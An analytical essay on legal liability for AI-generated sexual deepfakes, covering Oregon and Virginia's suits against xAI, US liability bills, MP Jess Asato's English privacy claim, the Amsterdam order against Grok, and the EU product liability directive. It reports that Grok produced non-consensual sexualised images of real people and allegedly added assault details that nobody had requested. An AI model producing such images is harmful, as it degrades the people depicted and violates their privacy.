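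States may find it easier to require disclosure. In March a federal judge in California found that xAI was unlikely to win its free-speech challenge to a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data (The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026)). Such a summary might help a claimant work out whether a developer had filtered its training data.

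### Oregon and Virginia sue over design

Oregon and Virginia have sued under consumer-protection law rather than a statute written for image generators. On November 23 they accused Musk's companies of harming consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) similarly reports the allegation that the companies disregarded safety while building and releasing the chatbot. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) adds the allegation that they promoted X and Grok as safe. The courts have not ruled on these claims.

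The promise of safety matters because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. If xAI told the public that Grok blocked sexual images of children and knew that Grok often did not, xAI cannot defend the statement as an editorial choice. Section 230 is also less of an obstacle because the statement was xAI's own, like YOLO's broken promise to unmask harassers.

It is harder to argue that Grok's design is itself unlawful. Virginia's Consumer Protection Act mostly lists deceptive practices, so a missing filter may violate it only if xAI misled people about the filter. xAI will point out that it advertised Grok as "spicy" and rebellious, which does not suggest strict filtering. But a consumer could take "spicy" to mean erotica and still believe that Grok would refuse to make a fake nude image of a classmate.

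A state can win such a case without proving several things that an injured person must prove. Under Virginia's act, the state need not prove damages when it seeks an order to stop a violation. Oregon's equivalent act requires a private claimant, but not the attorney general, to show a loss of money or property.

| | Injured person, in negligence or product liability | State, under consumer-protection law | Person pictured, under Minnesota's law |
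|---|---|---|---|
| What the company did wrong | Carelessness or a defect | Deception or another practice the statute forbids | Letting its service make the picture |
| Injury | Her own, and distress alone may not be enough | No individual injury needed for a court order | Mental anguish counts |
| Causation | The wrong probably caused her injury | No need to link the wrong to one person's injury | The service made the picture |
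| State of mind | Only for punitive damages | Wilfulness for civil penalties | None for compensation |

The difference in causation could decide a case. In the invented example, where a stricter system prompt would have prevented 40% of harmful images, no individual could prove that it would probably have prevented the image of her. A state that proved deception could still get a court order to change the prompt, because it would not have to identify which images the change would have prevented. It also would not have to prove that Grok is a product.

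States have practical advantages too. They never accepted X's terms of service, so xAI cannot use those terms to send their cases to Texas. They do not need a judge to certify a class. An attorney general can often demand documents before suing, whereas Doe must get past a motion to dismiss before she can count on seeing xAI's old prompts. But penalties usually go to the state, so a victim who wants compensation for her own distress may still have to sue. Evidence from a public trial could help her.

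Florida has sued OpenAI, and so has a group of eight states. A state that bases its claim on what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT's safety can avoid the hardest question in the Raine case, whether a different design would have saved one particular boy. OpenAI's openness about its models' failures could help it defend against such a claim, because it is harder to accuse a company of hiding failure rates it has published.

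### Two federal liability bills

Congress could settle some of these questions nationally. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous products. The US attorney general and the states could also sue. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive claimants' rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

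The bill's largest change for the Raines would be to end OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. For Doe, it would be the definition of harm, which includes emotional distress and damage to reputation. Both would still have to prove causation, and Congress cannot remove a free-speech defence by statute. In most cases, claimants bringing the design claim would also have to show a reasonable alternative design, so they would need evidence about filters and prompts that only the developer has. California claimants might prefer their state's rule, which shifts the burden of proof to the maker.

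The bill would hold a deployer (a business that uses someone else's model) liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Courts would have to decide whether writing a new system prompt is a substantial modification. It probably should not count as one if the developer sells the model for customers to use with their own system prompts and the new prompt only sets a tone. A prompt that switches off the developer's safety rules looks more like a substantial modification, and the business that wrote it is the obvious defendant.

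The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

Liability to third parties would help someone like Doe, who never used Grok. But the word "unintended" would be a problem for her, because Grok did what the user wanted. If the final text refers to what the developer intended, xAI's ban on undressing real people would help her by showing that xAI did not intend the picture. If the text covers only actions that nobody requested, such as an AI agent breaking into a stranger's computer, she would have no claim under it.

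## England and the European Union: privacy claims and the new product law, 2026

Jess Asato, the Labour MP for Lowestoft, sued xAI in the High Court in London on 3 June 2026 over conduct much like that in Jane Doe's case. She claims misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, but does not claim that Grok is a defective product or that xAI was careless. Her lawyers, from the firm AWO, argue that xAI's choices in designing and training Grok enabled users to make sexualised images of her. Misuse of private information and data protection law were both untested on the output of generative AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI* (2026).

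### What Asato alleges

On 6 January, during the surge of Grok images, Asato posted that using AI to strip women without their consent was a form of sexual assault. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that users began asking Grok for such images of her about five days later. Some showed her in a bikini with exaggerated breasts. Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) describes others that showed her with a swastika, or pregnant with quintuplets in a kitchen. A video based on a television interview showed her surrounded by men, being chloroformed and having her skirt lifted. Asato says X repeatedly rejected complaints and removed the material only after a lawyer contacted it.

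Like the American claimants, Asato's lawyers rely on Grok's system prompt and quote xAI's lines about adult sexual content and "good intent". Those lines come from two different published prompts, so she too will have to prove which one Grok was using in January. They also cite xAI's instruction not to help users who were clearly engaged in crime, according to The News International's *UK lawmaker sues Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualised images* (2026). That instruction offered Asato limited protection at the time. Sharing an intimate deepfake was already a crime in Britain, but creating one of an adult became an offence only in February 2026, after users had made the images.

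Asato's most useful allegation may be that Grok added details nobody had requested, such as the men pulling up her clothing. If Grok's text model added the assault when it described the video for the image tool, the system prompt could well have influenced what it wrote. That would connect the prompt to the harm more closely than Doe has so far. To prove it, Asato needs both the user's request and the text model's description.

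### The order she wants

On 28 July Asato asked for a compliance order under section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets a court tell a company that controls personal data what it must do to obey the law. She wants xAI to delete every copy of the images, stop training its systems on her data, and "implement effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok cannot generate images of her. She is also seeking damages and a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully. She was still seeking the order in late November.

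Her requests may be hard to reconcile. To block pictures of Asato in particular, xAI would need a way to recognise her, perhaps a stored template of her face, and data protection law treats biometric data used to identify people as especially sensitive. A rule against sexualising any real person without consent might avoid that problem and would also protect people who cannot afford to sue.

An order banning all images of Asato would cover political cartoons as well as abuse, so a judge might limit it to sexualised images. A permanent order would also be demanding, because xAI changes its models often and would have to check after each change that the block still worked.

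### Can an obvious fake breach someone's privacy?

xAI denied liability in a defence dated 29 October, which it filed under its current name, SpaceXSI. It said it had removed the images of Asato that broke its terms, including the chloroform video, according to Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). It argued that sensible people would recognise the images it had left up as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

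In an English claim for misuse of private information, the court first decides whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy. If she did, the court weighs her privacy against other people's freedom of expression. The House of Lords applied that approach in *Campbell v MGN* (2004), when it ruled for the model Naomi Campbell over newspaper coverage of her treatment for drug addiction, including a photograph of her outside a Narcotics Anonymous meeting.

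xAI's argument resembles one that succeeded in a defamation case, *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995). The *News of the World* had printed pornographic pictures with the faces of two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* added to them. The actors lost because the accompanying article made clear that the pictures were fake, and a reasonable reader would not have thought less of them.

Defamation protects a person's reputation, which a picture cannot easily damage if nobody believes it. Privacy law also protects dignity and control over private life. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), a dispute over a book about the folk singer Loreena McKennitt, the Court of Appeal held that information can be private even if it is false. Asato's solicitor, Lucie Audibert, similarly argues in Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato’s Grok case* (2026) that a deepfake image misuses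 private information if it looks exactly like someone and exists to degrade that person.

Asato seems to have the better argument on this point, at least for the sexual images. A viewer can know that a picture is fake and still see a realistic version of her body that she never agreed to show. However, *McKennitt* concerned claims about the singer's real life, and a court would have to extend that case's reasoning to a picture that reveals nothing true about Asato. xAI's argument is also less useful for the chloroform video, because xAI reportedly raised it about the images it had left online.

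A court balancing privacy against free expression could also reach different results for different images. Asato is a politician, so a picture of her with a swastika might be crude political satire. Putting her in a bikini because she complained about such pictures contributes almost nothing to political debate.

Asato must also show that xAI itself misused the information, not just that it failed to stop someone else from doing so. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), hackers had stolen customers' data from the company behind Currys PC World. The High Court rejected a customer's claim for misuse of private information because the company had not used or disclosed the data itself. The same reasoning could defeat a claim based only on a missing filter. Asato's answer is that this case is different because Grok generated the images and posted them from xAI's account.

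### Who controls the data in a picture?

In its defence to the data protection claim, xAI says it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". The argument matters because most duties under the UK GDPR (Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation) fall on the "controller", meaning whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data.

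Asato replied in a statement on 19 November that xAI admits that it built the model, rewrote users' requests to add graphic details, took images from across the internet and published the results from its own account, yet still presents itself as a "neutral bystander". If that is a fair summary of the defence, xAI has conceded a lot.

A company can be a controller of personal data without choosing the content. In *Google Spain* (2014), a man objected that searches for his name led to old newspaper notices about the sale of his property to recover debts. Google had not written the notices, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the company was a controller because it decided how its search engine collected, organised and displayed information.

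The same court divided responsibility by stage in *Fashion ID* (2019). An online clothes shop had installed Facebook's "Like" button, which sent visitors' data to Facebook. The court held that the shop was jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. English trial judges generally still follow EU rulings from before 2021, so Asato can ask the court to look at each step separately. xAI's argument is strong only for the first step, in which the user chose her as the target and typed the request. If her account is right, xAI decided how its system would then rewrite that request, find pictures of her, generate a new one and publish it.

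A later EU ruling would help her more, though it does not bind an English judge. In *Russmedia* (2025), a user of a Romanian website had posted an advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The Court of Justice held that the website's operator was also a controller and had to check for advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. xAI had less excuse than that operator, because its own system made the picture.

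### Data protection by design

Asato's claim cites five articles of the UK GDPR, which cover the basic principles of data protection, the need for a lawful reason to process data, stricter rules for sensitive data, the right to object, and data protection by design. The last, Article 25, is closest to an American design claim. It requires a controller to build in appropriate safeguards, taking account of available technology, cost, and the likelihood and severity of the risks.

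Those are much the same considerations as in Learned Hand's formula. A judge applying Article 25 could ask whether a request filter or an output classifier was available, what it would have cost and how much harm xAI should have expected. The duty applies both when a company plans its processing and during the processing itself, so it would cover a system prompt that xAI changed long after releasing Grok.

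The claim has several advantages over negligence. The 2018 Act expressly allows compensation for distress. A controller must be able to show that it complied with the basic principles, which helps a claimant who cannot inspect the system. If xAI and a user were both responsible for the same processing, Asato could recover all her compensation from xAI, whereas Doe might recover only xAI's share of her damages for distress.

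Article 25 does not require perfect safeguards, so a careful developer could defend itself if one harmful picture got through. But that defence might not defeat a claim that the developer had no lawful reason to process the person's photograph that way. Unlike the Minnesota law, data protection law has exceptions for journalism and art, which could protect some political cartoons.

Article 25 is less useful against a company that publishes a model for others to run, because it applies to controllers, not to software makers as such. If someone downloads a Stability AI model and uses it at home to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph, Stability has probably not decided why or how to process that photograph. Stability may be a controller of the pictures it used in training, but that would help the colleague only if she appeared in them or could link the training to her own harm.

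Mass claims are also difficult. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court refused to let one man claim a standard sum for millions of iPhone users without evidence of what each had suffered. That case concerned an earlier statute, but a lawyer for thousands of women would probably still have to show how Grok's images affected each of them. This could matter for Asato's claim, which she hopes others will join.

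### The Amsterdam order

A Dutch court has already used data protection law to restrict Grok. Offlimits, a foundation that fights online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two companies behind X in February 2026. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), dated 26 March, prohibits xAI from producing or distributing images that undress residents of the Netherlands without their express consent. xAI faces a penalty of €100,000 for each day it disobeys, up to €10 million.

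The companies said they wanted to stop such images and had already taken effective measures. But on 9 March, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he agreed. The companies' lawyers wrote to Offlimits the same day to defend the safeguards, which they had described on 6 March as ruling out such images. The judge also noticed that the companies claimed it was impossible to make child abuse images with Grok while arguing that nobody could guarantee complete compliance.

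xAI argued that users made the pictures and "used Grok as a tool". The judge answered that this did not prevent an order, because xAI controlled what Grok could do and was the right company to stop the images. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, explains that the companies had to prevent unlawful output even though other people typed the requests.

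Asato cannot rely on the ruling for everything she wants. It was an interim decision, Offlimits did not claim damages, and the judge expressly left open whether xAI was liable for the images. The judge treated xAI as a controller when deciding whether a Dutch court could hear the case, partly because xAI's privacy policy identified it as one. But a company can be the controller of its customers' data without being a controller of the data in every photograph they submit. To get her order under section 167, Asato will probably have to prove that xAI was a controller of the data in the images of her.

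The part of the Dutch order about child abuse images is closer to negligence. Such images may show imaginary children, so they do not necessarily involve anyone's personal data. The judge instead relied on a Dutch rule against breaching unwritten standards of proper behaviour, and thought it sufficiently plausible that the companies were culpably contributing to online abuse. This supports the idea that a company can act wrongfully by leaving a system too easy to abuse, but the order does not decide who would receive compensation.

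### Why she did not plead negligence or product liability

Asato often talks about Grok as if she were bringing a product liability claim. In ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026), she compares it to a faulty car, whose maker cannot undo an injury by recalling the car later. *British Lawmaker Sues Musk's xAI Over Sexualized Grok Images* (James, 2026) reports that Ravi Naik, her legal director at AWO, described the case as one of the first to test "liability for the design of an AI system". Her lawyers do not appear to have explained publicly why she left out negligence and product liability, but there are good reasons under English law to do so.

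The main obstacle to a negligence claim is that distress alone is generally not enough. In *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007), workers exposed to asbestos had harmless changes in their lungs and worried that they would become seriously ill. The House of Lords held that neither the changes nor the worry was enough for a claim. The judge in *Warren* applied the same rule to a customer upset by the theft of his data. Someone whose main injury is psychological generally needs a recognised psychiatric illness to claim, and the news reports do not suggest that Asato claims to have one.

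She would also have to prove that xAI owed her a duty of care. English law does not usually make people liable for failing to prevent someone else's deliberate wrong, but there are exceptions for those who create the danger or control the wrongdoer. xAI built and ran the system that made the pictures, so this obstacle looks less serious than the rule on distress. However, the judge in *Warren* was unwilling to create a duty in negligence where data protection law already imposed one.

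The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products in Great Britain, but it defines a product as "any goods or electricity", which fits physical objects better than software. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), a case about faulty software for a local council, an appeal judge suggested that a disk containing a program was goods but the program alone was not. Grok's users receive no disk, so on that view Grok may not be a product under the Act. The question was still open when the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, consulted on how far the Act covers harm from AI, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*.

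Even if a court accepted that Grok was a product, the Act would still cover only death, personal injury and damage to private property. Its definition of personal injury includes impairment of someone's mental condition, so a psychiatric illness might qualify, but ordinary distress and loss of privacy probably would not. A better definition of "product" would not be enough to give Asato a claim.

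Other British laws do not fill the gap. Audibert points out that victims cannot sue under the Online Safety Act, which regulators enforce. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to supply tools for generating fake intimate images, but a prosecution would not by itself give Asato the order she wants against xAI.

### Proposals to change the 1987 Act

The Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law, is reviewing the Act. *Product Liability* (2025), the review's terms of reference, calls the Act "no longer fit for purpose". The commission opened a public consultation on 8 October 2026, will accept responses until 14 January 2027 and expects to publish its final report late in 2027. Parliament would still have to act before the law changed.

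On its *Product liability* page, the Law Commission provisionally proposes treating software and AI systems as products, including those supplied online, and extending the definition to design features of social media platforms. That would spare English courts much of the argument seen over Character.AI and Instagram about whether there was a product.

The commission also proposes that courts should sometimes presume a defect, which the developer could then try to disprove, when a claimant faces exceptional difficulty in getting evidence. Its proposed new rules for psychiatric harm might help someone who became ill after seeing fake images of herself, but psychiatric harm is narrower than distress. Unless the final rules go further than the summary suggests, someone in Asato's position would still need data protection or privacy law.

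### The new EU directive

The European Union has already rewritten its product law. The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. Asato cannot rely on the directive, because Britain has left the EU and her images date from January.

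The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes strict liability and treats software, including AI systems, as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. A developer such as OpenAI could not avoid the directive by arguing that its chatbot is a service.

However, the directive does not treat information as a product. The Court of Justice had already ruled the same way in *Krone-Verlag* (2021), the European counterpart of the mushroom case. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat pain with grated horseradish and to leave it on for hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

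A system prompt is also text, but it works as a setting rather than as advice, and the directive's definition of a component includes intangible items that a maker builds into a product. A court should therefore readily treat the prompt as part of the system. A claim based on one wrong answer from a chatbot will be harder to make, because the developer could compare the answer to the newspaper's tip.

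### Foreseeable use and misuse

A product is defective under the directive if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse "that is not unreasonable under the circumstances". The directive gives the examples of an inattentive machine operator and a child.

The directive does not settle how much abuse a developer must design against, so the courts will have to decide. Developers will argue that making a sexual picture of a stranger is thoroughly unreasonable. That may be true of the user's behaviour, but it is a poor excuse for a design that invites the request. The public is surely entitled to expect some protection against a one-line request to undress someone, particularly when other image generators block such requests.

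A developer would gain little by warning users or banning the misuse in its terms, because the directive says warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. If a defect and another person's act, such as a user's misuse, together cause the damage, the victim can recover in full from the developer, who may then try to recover some of the money from that person.

### If the developer changes the prompt

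Older product law mostly judged a product as it was when the maker supplied it. The directive treats a product as still under the maker's control while the maker can update it. If an update makes the product unsafe, the maker cannot defend itself by proving that the original version was sound.

Suppose a developer releases an image generator in January 2027 with a system prompt that includes a sentence forbidding sexualised pictures of real people. In March it deletes the sentence to make the product less restrictive, and the next day a user makes a sexual picture of a woman in France. The developer would be responsible for the March version, even though it had not released a new model. Restoring the sentence a day later would not by itself prove that the shorter prompt was defective, because under the directive no update is enough on its own to prove that the earlier version was defective.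 The woman could still use the two versions to show that a safer design was possible.

The new rules do not apply to products already on the market merely because people still use them, and Grok has been available since 2023. But the directive treats a product as newly placed on the market when its maker substantially modifies it, including through a software update. Removing a rule against sexualising real people from a system prompt might count as a substantial modification if it created a serious risk that the developer had not allowed for in its original assessment, though correcting a typing error would not. xAI could therefore face argument over whether the old or new rules apply to each change in Grok.

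The directive partly exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. The exemption could protect a volunteer who posts a modified image generator online, but it would not protect a company that builds the same software into a paid app, or Stability AI if it released the model in the course of its business.

### Evidence and presumptions

The law firm CMS notes that the directive gives claimants access to documents and allows courts to presume a defect in some cases. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. This will be an important change in countries where claimants have had little access to a company's internal documents. In the French example, the woman could ask for both prompts, the dates the developer used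 them, and any tests of how they affected the pictures.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses to disclose evidence that the court has ordered, or if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. The European Parliament voted by 569 to 45 in March 2026 for a ban on AI services that undress people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026). Breaking such a ban might support the presumption if a court regards the ban as a product safety rule.

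Once the claimant has proved a defect and suffered the kind of damage it typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage, but the developer can rebut this. In the invented figures, a stricter prompt would have prevented 40% of harmful images, and a stricter prompt with filters 90%. If the only defect was the missing sentence in the prompt, the developer could argue that the picture would probably have got through anyway, because 60% of harmful images still would have. It could not argue this if the defect was the lack of both the stricter prompt and the filters.

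The developer would need test results to make that argument. In America the lack of such tests hurts Doe, but under the directive it could hurt the developer more. That gives companies a good reason to measure how well their instructions work before someone sues.

A court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. How much this helps will depend on what judges mean by "likely". If they require a probability above 50%, the woman may gain little.

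### Where the claim would fail

The person in a fake image is most likely to lose over the kind of damage she suffered. The directive covers death, physical injury and psychological injury, as well as damage to certain property and data. Psychological injury must be medically recognised, and the directive says it must affect the person's general state of health. An invasion of privacy is not enough by itself, and neither is a purely financial loss. If similar events happened in the EU with a product that the directive covered, the results for the American claimants might look like this:

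| Claimant | Harm alleged | Would the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Doe | Distress and about five hours' lost pay | Not without a medically recognised injury |
| A Tennessee teenager | Cannot sleep without medical help | Possibly, with medical evidence |
| Mariah Hill and Garrett Works | What their lawyers call AI-induced psychosis | Probably, if doctors confirm an illness |
| Adam Raine's parents | Their son's death | Yes, though national law decides what relatives can claim |

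Even claimants with qualifying injuries would have to show that the system was defective, and the developer could contest causation. But Doe's claim would probably fail before a court reached those questions. If the same picture made her ill enough to need treatment, she could recover for the illness and the resulting loss of pay, and national law might also allow compensation for her suffering.

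This result is strange, because two women could suffer the same invasion of privacy from the same defective design and only the one with a diagnosis could claim under the product law. Requiring a diagnosis does at least keep strict liability from covering every upsetting output. The directive leaves other claims intact, so a woman without a diagnosis could still seek compensation for distress under the GDPR. She would then face the question xAI has raised against Asato, which is whether the developer was a controller of the data in the picture.
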